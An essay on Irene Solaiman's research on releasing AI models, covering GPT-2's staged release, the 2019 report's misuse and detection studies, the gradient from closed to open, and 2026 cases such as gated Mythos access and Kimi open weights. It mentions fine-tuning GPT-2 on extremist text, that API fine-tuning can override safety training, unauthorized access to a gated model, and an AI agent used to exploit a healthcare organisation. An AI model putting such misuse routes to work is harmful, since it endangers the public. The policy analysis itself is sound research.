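# Irene Solaiman on releasing AI models: from GPT-2's staged release to the gradient of release

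## Who Irene Solaiman is and how GPT-2 was released

Irene Solaiman is an American AI policy researcher known mainly for her work on how developers release AI models, including to whom, in what form and how fast. In 2019 she worked at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. That year the company released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, because its staff feared people might misuse the largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave the company's account of that release. Solaiman later moved to Hugging Face, whose website lets people share and download models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which she wrote there, described release as a range of options from fully closed to fully open.

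Solaiman helped to hold a model back at one company, then moved to another whose business depends on shared models. The move could suggest that she changed her views to suit her new employer. To judge whether she did, we first need to know how much of each of the two texts is hers, and then compare what they argue.

### Models, weights and copies

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a given text. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It makes these estimates through a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, software runs the model on real text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. The learned numbers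 are called weights, and researchers use the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's size.

Training is the expensive part, and it produces a file of numbers called weights. At four bytes per number, the weights of the largest GPT-2 take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with that file, a suitable computer and fairly standard code can run the model without asking its maker.

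They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that its weights adjust to them. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the resulting version could write a review for a given star rating and product category. Someone who wants a thousand fake reviews can use the same technique, so a developer who publishes weights has to consider what others could turn the model into as well as how it behaves when released.

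A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With hosted access, people use the model through an interface the provider runs, such as a web page. With API access, their own software sends requests to the model, within limits the provider sets. In both cases the weights stay on the provider's servers, and its staff can watch for abuse and close accounts. The provider can also gate access by granting it only to approved people or organisations.

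None of this works well once the weights are out. Existing copies keep working even if the company deletes the download link. Solaiman writes in her 2023 paper that a provider can revoke gated, hosted access but cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass downloaded weights to others. Downloading also makes it easier to remove safety controls such as content filters. She still considers gating a useful barrier, though an imperfect one.

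Open-weight models are easy to confuse with fully open systems. People can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data or code private. In a fully open system, all components are public, including the training data. A component is anything the developer could release separately, such as weights, data, code or documentation.

### What OpenAI feared in February 2019

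OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found through links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate with limited success, and it beat earlier systems on several standard tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. On subjects common on the internet, such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, but on technical subjects it could do badly. Sometimes it wrote about fires burning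 under water. A page of coherent machine-written text was new in 2019, though GPT-2 was much weaker than the chatbots that came later.

OpenAI listed four malicious uses that its staff could imagine:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, the kind that trick people into giving away passwords

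In the report that followed, Solaiman and colleagues shortened the list to fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media. People were already doing these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model that writes passable text on demand would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. The company also listed uses it welcomed, including writing assistants and better translation.

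OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, along with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. The press remembered GPT-2 as the model that was too dangerous to release, and The Next Web still used that phrase in a headline nine months later, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). OpenAI was more tentative, calling the decision an experiment and adding that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

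### Four releases in nine months

The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy in public again after six months. The plan got its name in May, when the company added an update to the same post and described staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were there so that people could study each model, discuss its implications and see what its release had done before the next one came out. The report and OpenAI's posts give this sequence:

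| 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million parameters | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text; a simple detector for GPT-2's writing |
| August | 774 million parameters | First version of the report; a template contract for sharing models with outside researchers |
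| November | 1.5 billion parameters | Updated report; a more accurate detector |

Older accounts sometimes give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, which were OpenAI's original counts for the same models.

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models, which were still unreleased, with selected partners. By August it had formal partnerships with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In the terms above, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was under gated access during those months. OpenAI published its weights on 5 November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It said it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

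Each of the four steps was irreversible. If the May model had proved very useful to spammers, OpenAI could have cancelled the August and November releases, but it could not have withdrawn the May model. A staged release gives the developer time and information before the next step, and its value depends on what the developer learns between releases.

### Solaiman's part in the release

Profiles of Solaiman tend to credit her with the approach as a whole. MIT Technology Review put her on its 2023 list of young innovators, and its profile, Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), says that she "led a new approach to the release of GPT-2" and recommended releasing models in phases. TechCrunch used almost the same words to introduce an interview with her, which survives in a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *Women In AI*. Neither outlet gave a month for her contribution, which matters because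 the decision in February to withhold GPT-2 was separate from the work over the following months on how and when to release it.

Solaiman is not among the seven people who signed OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 (Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever), nor among the people they thanked. Three OpenAI staff discussed the model that day on an 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, and she was not one of them. She was also not among the eight people who signed the May update that gave staged release its name.

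No document supports the claim that Solaiman was behind the February decision, and the claim doesn't appear even in the two admiring profiles. Bylines are weak evidence, though, since people can shape decisions without signing the blog post, and she may have argued for a phased release in meetings that left no public record.

Solaiman is listed first on the August report, where the names are in descending order of contribution, according to a note under the author list. Taken together, the evidence suggests that she led the study and written defence of the staged release while it was under way, after colleagues had announced the decision to hold the model back.

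The report is still a company document, titled "OpenAI Report". The August version has eight authors, seven at OpenAI and one, Ariel Herbert-Voss, at Harvard, and the November version has fifteen. In the statement "we chose a staged release process", "we" means OpenAI. Solaiman is the first author, so it is fair to hold her to the report's general argument, but not to treat any single sentence as her private opinion, since fourteen other people and an employer also had to accept it.

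### From OpenAI to Hugging Face

Besides working on release at OpenAI, Solaiman started and led the company's research on bias and social impact and led its public policy work, according to SCAI's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. She later studied ways of adapting the behaviour of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Her work on bias is relevant to her later writing because outsiders need some access to a model to test it for bias.

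She then spent nearly a year building AI policy at Zillow, an American property-listings company, and joined Hugging Face in 2022. A list of her articles on Hugging Face's site includes a comment on American research policy dated 1 August 2022. She was head of global policy for some time, and still introduced herself that way in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk published on 31 May 2025. According to Wikipedia's article on her, she has been chief policy officer since 2025. If that year is right, her title changed in the second half of it. Wikipedia is weak evidence for a job title, though nothing contradicts it.

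Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, datasets and small applications. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the site held more than 3 million models and had more than 18 million users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies sales of roughly $150 million a year.

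Hugging Face makes its money from services around the shared files, such as paid hosting and business accounts. More than 200,000 companies use the site to find, compare, adapt and run models, and they come because other people have put models there. If the leading developers all kept their weights on their own servers, it would have much less to offer paying customers. Its head of policy therefore works for a firm with a direct commercial interest in weights being shared.

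In 2019, though, Hugging Face, Solaiman's future employer, was also careful. It was sympathetic to OpenAI's staged release and to some extent copied it. That May it released a demonstration chatbot built on GPT-2 models and published a discussion of the ethics of doing so, but decided not to release the large version. OpenAI noted this approvingly in its August update. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, was among the people who commented on drafts of the 2019 report.

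The 2023 paper is easier to attribute. Solaiman is its only author, although she writes "we" throughout. She published it in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held in Chicago that June. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Hugging Face for funding the research and several people for comments on drafts, including Miles Brundage, who had signed the February 2019 announcement and was second author of the report.

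## Staged release: the 2019 report's argument and evidence

Solaiman and colleagues never set out their case for releasing GPT-2 in steps as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Larger models are easier to misuse, because they write coherent text more reliably.
2. Delay gives researchers time to build defences and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads.
3. What a developer learns from smaller models can guide its decisions about larger ones.
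4. Delay is worth something even if other people can build the same model.

The report states the first three openly. The fourth is implicit, but the argument depends heavily on it, because a delay protects nobody if anyone can get around it. OpenAI and its partners gathered evidence on all four, though it is much better for some than for others.

### Size and misuse

The best evidence on model size came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, who tested whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news. In their first experiment, they gave GPT-2 the first one or two paragraphs of a real New York Times article to continue. Each of three model sizes produced 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. (Another footnote in the report says they kept the best two or three of 25.) Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about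 66% of the time. They judged the two larger models' articles credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles.

Those results apply to a propagandist who has an editor to pick the best drafts. Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking to reflect spam and mass disinformation, which are produced without an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 at 355 million parameters, 6.72 at 774 million and 6.91 at 1.5 billion. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the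 difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

The study had weaknesses. All the stories grew from one sentence about one event, and the researchers tested the model sizes one after another, so changes in the news or in who signed up could have affected the comparison. Still, it supports the premise up to 774 million parameters, but offers little support beyond that. Kreps and McCain's write-up is dated October, and OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter model in August, so the model that produced the bigger jump in credibility was already public by the time OpenAI had this evidence.

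How easily a model can be abused also depends on more than its size. Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and compared the vocabulary and topics of the outputs. The outputs mostly matched the ideology of their source, although the white supremacist version produced a passage attacking Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially after fine-tuning.

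### What researchers and readers did with the time

In May, OpenAI released a simple detector that uses the frequency of words and word pairs to predict whether GPT-2 or a person wrote a text. Half the test texts were human-written, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The detector was 88% accurate on the smallest model's writing but only 74% on the largest's. Limiting GPT-2 to its 40 most likely choices for each next word makes its writing less varied and easier to detect. Accuracy on that writing was 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

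By November, OpenAI's researchers had built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text. It detected text generated by the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy.

A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 posts, and the detector errs equally often on human and machine text. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. Solaiman and colleagues did not expect detectors to be enough. They also wanted platforms to look at metadata, such as how quickly someone writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

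So researchers did use the time, but there is much less sign that the public did. Eight months after GPT-2 made headlines, some readers in the second Cornell study suspected "fake news", but none indicated that a machine might have written it. Many who noticed errors or missing sources still found the story credible because it seemed plausible. GLTR, a tool that highlights improbable words, raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%. But staged release doesn't give such a tool to the people who read the fake news.

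### What OpenAI could learn before the next release

To judge whether the next release was safe, OpenAI's staff sorted potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and few resources, who might be ideologues or just curious. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build something like a spambot. The highest tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

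The staff then watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Programmers had shared bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, but the staff saw no clear sign of anyone sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. By November some people were discussing spam and phishing, but the staff saw no sign that anyone had started writing code.

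This method can only catch people who plan in public, and a state intelligence service has no reason to do that. Solaiman and colleagues considered the highest tier the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2 but also the hardest to observe, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting it. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Finding little discussion of misuse on forums was therefore decent evidence about amateurs, but almost no evidence about the most capable group. They admitted this, and concluded only that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought. They did not say how much misuse would have stopped the next release, so it is hard to know what finding would have changed the decision.

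Findings from smaller models also did not always hold for larger ones. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in bias on gender, race or religion between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models, but detectors trained on a smaller model's text did worse on a larger model's.

Some of the most useful findings came from partners who worked directly with the unreleased models. Under the template agreement in the report, a partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. The partner also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which could be withheld only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

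A developer that can block research on its own product on "safety grounds" could also use that vague phrase to block embarrassing research. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI abused the clause, and Middlebury's appendix includes the unflattering judgment that models like GPT-2 are a "significant and novel threat to civil society". But the partners were not independent reviewers, because Kreps, McCain and the three Middlebury researchers all co-authored the November report.

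### The dispute over release and the copies of GPT-2

Many researchers thought OpenAI should have published the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. EFF, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before OpenAI released its research. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, called for full release.

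Jack Clark, the report's third author, later agreed in part with the critics. He wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its list of misuses, though the study of fake news was a helpful exception.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. People can spot crude campaigns by their repeated wording, but GPT-2 could produce any number of different comments at almost no cost. Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within months anyway, and accepted that large companies and governments could build their own. He supported withholding the model mainly because this gave lawmakers a chance to respond and let researchers argue about release while the stakes were still low.

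In August 2019 two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from that month, reported that neither had a background in language modelling and that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he reported that his model matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

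By November, Solaiman and colleagues had rejected "security through obscurity", the hope that attackers will fail because they don't know how something works. OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could rebuild the largest one whether or not OpenAI published it. Much the same was true in February, when OpenAI published its technical paper. Solaiman and colleagues still defend the delay, because they think staged release mainly affects the lower and middle tiers. A spammer who can download a file but can't train a model has to wait for someone to publish one, whereas a state does not. This is a reasonable defence of the fourth premise, but it also limits the premise. The spammer had to wait only until the Brown students published their copy, about six months after the announcement.

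Clark suspects that the slow release made things worse by provoking people to build copies and prove OpenAI wrong. No one can test this, though the Brown students' motive is consistent with it. He also doubts that anyone could have held the technology back for long. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and puts the cost in 2024 at about $250. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at around $20.

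Rowan Zellers made a different case for release, arguing that defenders need the generator. He and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that researchers should release strong generators publicly.

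Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Their own results gave them a better answer, because RoBERTa, which isn't built for writing text, consistently beat a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity at detecting GPT-2's writing. A detector does need examples of that writing, but a developer can publish them and withhold the weights, as OpenAI did in May. Zellers still has a point about fine-tuning, since outsiders can't study how well altered versions evade detection unless they can alter the model. In practice the two teams released their models in similar ways. Zellers and colleagues at first limited their largest model to researchers, then released it fully some months later, when other large models were already public. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that in future reviewers might study a smaller model's code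 and vote on whether to release the full one.

The report ends with three recommendations: build frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its harms, set up shared systems for studying risk, and open channels between AI organisations. OpenAI had negotiated each partnership separately, so Solaiman and her co-authors proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. They also recognised that every additional partner makes a leak more likely. They called for better channels because OpenAI, before it announced GPT-2, did not know whether other labs were about to build something similar, which largely determines how useful a delay is.

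### How the forecasts turned out

Solaiman and colleagues expected language models to move onto personal devices. Hugging Face had already prepared the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to run on iPhones. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running a version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, on a laptop. That version had 27 billion parameters, 18 times as many as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI held back.

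They were also right that people would get more control over what models write. Kreps and McCain's first experiment relied on picking the best few of many drafts. Four years later, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) included an example in which ChatGPT turned one false sentence, that Barack Obama was planning a coup, into a fluent news report.

A third forecast was that there would be more analysis of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the field, is one example, and it cites a later paper on AI-written news by Kreps, McCain and Brundage.

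The forecast most important for release was that easier tools would let more people, including those with less skill, use language models, some of them for harm. The authors compared the danger to LOIC, a program that let people attack websites with almost no expertise. Clark thinks this is roughly what happened. He and his colleagues had imagined an "evil OpenAI", but much of the disruptive use came only with very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.

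Hacking has since followed the same pattern. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The security company CrowdStrike described one case in which an attacker pointed an AI agent at a healthcare organisation in Argentina with only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

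Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency found no new kinds of weakness and no new capability in the tools, only changes in the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. This supports the 2019 forecast about skill, though that forecast concerned harm from generated text, not hacking. Some of the attackers were also buying illegal access to models that were still on a provider's servers, which complicates the case for keeping weights private.

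### What became of the disinformation fear

The fears that prompted the staged release have proved less accurate. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's February 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the misuse mattered less than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably mass-producing low-grade text for money, which was not on the list. This is the judgement of a well-placed participant, who did not measure the harm.

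A later study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), found the pattern its title describes. If ordinary newspapers publish machine-written text, detecting it gives little indication of whether a story is false. In some of the test articles in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), a model places a given fact in an invented context. A platform that wants to stop such articles has to check their claims, which OpenAI's detectors were never designed to do.

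The staged release probably wasn't what prevented serious misuse, because anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019. If serious misuse came only with better models, as Clark believes, then GPT-2's own weakness was probably the main obstacle, and the nine-month delay made little difference.

In a March 2025 post about safety, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, the report's second author, had left the company by then, and he objected. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that none of the caution rested on that belief, and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He worried that the company was now setting a burden of proof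 that would let it keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage and Clark mostly address different questions. Clark asks whether OpenAI predicted the harm correctly, and by his own account it got the timing and scale wrong. Brundage asks whether it was reasonable to wait and see, given what anyone knew in February 2019. I think Brundage has the stronger case on that question, because the delay was short and nobody had yet studied what people would do with such a model.

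## The gradient of release and its extension to access

Staged release let OpenAI avoid a choice between publishing GPT-2 at once and keeping it secret. By 2023 developers had tried several other ways of releasing a model, and Solaiman arranged them in order from fully closed to fully open. She called this order a gradient and divided it into six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
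|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce the system or show selected outputs | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | An interface on the provider's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
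| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data | BigScience's BLOOM, EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney make images, and the other systems write text. Solaiman classified systems by how their developers first released them, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it.

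The step from hosted to API access matters most to researchers, because it lets their software run a whole set of test questions on a model. Researchers used one such program to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

### What openness gains and costs

Solaiman argues that the more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to audit and study, and the harder it is for anyone to control. Her other main argument for access is that the few organisations with the data, computers and customers to build and run the largest systems have the power to decide how those systems behave. Most of these organisations are in Western countries, though people use their products all over the world, and the people a system harms rarely work for the company that made it.

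There is good evidence that openness helps auditors. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared six image generators and found Stable Diffusion by far the most open. Researchers could examine its training data, where they found legal problems and disturbing content. They could not have done the same for OpenAI's DALL-E, which was completely closed.

The argument for keeping a model closed is that a provider can cap outputs per user, block certain requests and log what people ask for only while the model stays on its servers. Licences still apply after a download. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, for example, both came with a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. But a licensor can hardly enforce such a licence without seeing what users do.

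Keeping a model on a server doesn't make it safe. Some attacks need only query access, and fine-tuning through an API can override a closed model's safety training. Someone also has to decide what to block. Stable Diffusion's makers made a value judgement when they chose a filter that mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through. Gating access has a similar problem, because the company that chooses the approved users keeps the power that access was supposed to spread.

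Solaiman also divides the components of a system into three overlapping groups:

- the model itself, meaning its weights or some way to query and adapt it
- components for risk analysis, such as training data, test results and documentation
- components for replication, such as training code, training settings and a technical paper

A developer can release one group of components and withhold another, which a single scale from closed to open doesn't show. A developer that documents its training data but keeps the weights lets outsiders look for bias without giving them a model they could misuse. If it instead publishes the weights and doesn't describe the data, it gives up control of the model, and auditors still can't check what it was trained on.

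### The survey, and the picture in 2026

Solaiman charted where prominent systems released from 2018 to 2022 fell on the gradient. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be near the open end, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Google and DeepMind most often closed their systems completely, while OpenAI most often gave limited access. The most open systems came from smaller groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI.

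Limits on access became more common after GPT-2, but the survey isn't enough to establish whether GPT-2 caused this. Models were also becoming larger and more valuable. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in 2020, and a company that charges for queries has a reason to keep its weights private regardless of its views on misuse. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may need more safeguards, and notes that many large companies had become able to build such models and keep them closed.

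Solaiman's sample is also limited because she drew it from existing lists, did not try to include everything and left out fine-tuned versions. She recorded only the first release method, so a model that opened up later still counts as closed. Size did not strictly determine how open a release was either, since BLOOM and OPT-175B each had about 175 billion parameters and downloadable weights.

By 2026 the link between size and closedness had weakened much further. In July Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 and soon afterwards published its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 450 times the six billion in the survey. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic, at a much lower cost per task. Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that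 the model still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Earlier that year, two other Moonshot models and one from Z.ai, another Chinese company, had each been the leading open-weight model.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company might be on the wrong side of history about openness, and that it later released a strong open-weight model. In 2023 Solaiman thought it unclear whether open releases would put pressure on closed companies. OpenAI's change of course suggests that they did, though the company still keeps its strongest models closed.

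### Where the ordering breaks down

Five of the six levels describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment. Staged release describes how that changes over time, so it doesn't fit between "fully closed" and "hosted". In the summer of 2019, anyone could download the smaller GPT-2 models, while only approved partners could use the largest. GPT-2 was at two levels at once, and the smaller models were more open than ChatGPT has ever been. It would be clearer to treat staging as a way of moving through the other levels.

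Solaiman defines a staged release as one that happens over a predetermined period, which the developer uses to study and reduce risks. GPT-2's release fits this definition imperfectly, since OpenAI's first announcement had no timetable for releasing the larger models.

Gating is also hard to place on the gradient, because Solaiman treats it as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Releases therefore differ in at least two ways, in what users can do and in who the users are. Suppose one company lets 50 laboratories download a model and another lets everybody query one through a web page. The laboratories can do more with their model, but far more people can use the other one, so no single ordering can settle which is more open.

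A developer can lose control of its model's place on the gradient, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022. The company offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. As Solaiman argues, a developer that wants time to study a model between stages has to protect the weights in the meantime. She estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

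#### Claude Mythos Preview

Two releases from 2026 are useful tests of her levels because they came long after she drew them up. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a "gated research preview" for 11 partner organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations used the model through APIs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) confirms that Amazon's cloud service admitted only organisations on an approved list.

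On the gradient, this is API access, the same level as a model that any paying customer can query. The two differ only in gating, which was the most important fact about this release. The gating was imperfect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement. But they had access to a service, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic, unlike Stability AI after its leak, had a chance to shut them out.

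*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens the release to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Both companies publicised a danger and then limited access, but they widened access in different ways. OpenAI published larger and larger models until everyone had the weights, whereas Anthropic added users to its approved list, including about 150 organisations, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same page says that a later version, Mythos 5, became unavailable because of American export controls, and that Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved it.

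Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, on the same page, are harder to place on the gradient because they are the same underlying model with two kinds of access. Vetted organisations get Mythos, while Anthropic developed Fable for broader release, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as hacking. The gradient can accommodate both if a "system" means a model together with its safeguards, but readers can then tell little from the level alone about who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

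#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on 24 October, but at first people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that until the weights came out, the label described "an intention" and nobody outside the company could check the model's test results. The weights were public by 5 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face.

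The interval was about as long as Stable Diffusion's, but Moonshot had planned it. Less than two weeks is too short for the kind of research Solaiman had in mind, even though the move from hosted and API access to downloadable weights looks like staging. When Moonshot left a similar gap after launching K3, it explained that it was settling technical details with the companies that would run the model. Those delays were probably meant more to ensure a smooth launch than to allow time to study risk.

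Moonshot did some safety work on K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data. According to Maier, Moonshot also measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability. Unlike a filter on a server, this change remains after someone downloads the weights, though a user with enough hardware and the right data could try to train the skill back in.

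### Two criticisms

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, object to judging openness by a single feature, such as whether people can download the weights. They scored 40 text generators and six image generators on 14 dimensions each, including training data, code, documentation and licence. A system earned one point for each open dimension, half a point for each partially open one and nothing for a closed one.

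They compare BloomZ with Llama 2. BloomZ, a chat version of BLOOM, came with its training code, detailed descriptions of its data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta called Llama 2 open source too, but released only scripts for running it and made users request the weights. It said little about the training data beyond calling it a new mix from publicly available sources, and it did not publish the more than one million human judgements it used for fine-tuning. On the gradient, Llama 2 counts as a gated downloadable model, as does any better-documented model whose maker withholds one component.

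They call this "open-washing", which means taking credit for openness while hiding what outsiders most need to examine. The incentive to do this was growing, because the draft EU AI Act they examined exempted openly licensed models from some documentation duties.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite Solaiman for the idea that openness comes in degrees, so they are refining her approach as much as criticising it. She had already separated the components, but five of her six levels depend mainly on how people access the model. A component score corrects that, but the simple version weights every dimension equally, so a convenient software package can count as much as open training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weightings may suit other purposes. The score also measures only openness, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a release is wise.

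Nobel and colleagues extend the idea in a law article by giving each component, including the computers and the people who do the work, its own spectrum. They worry that lawmakers who see only "open" and "closed" will consider banning open models outright when a rule about one component might be enough.

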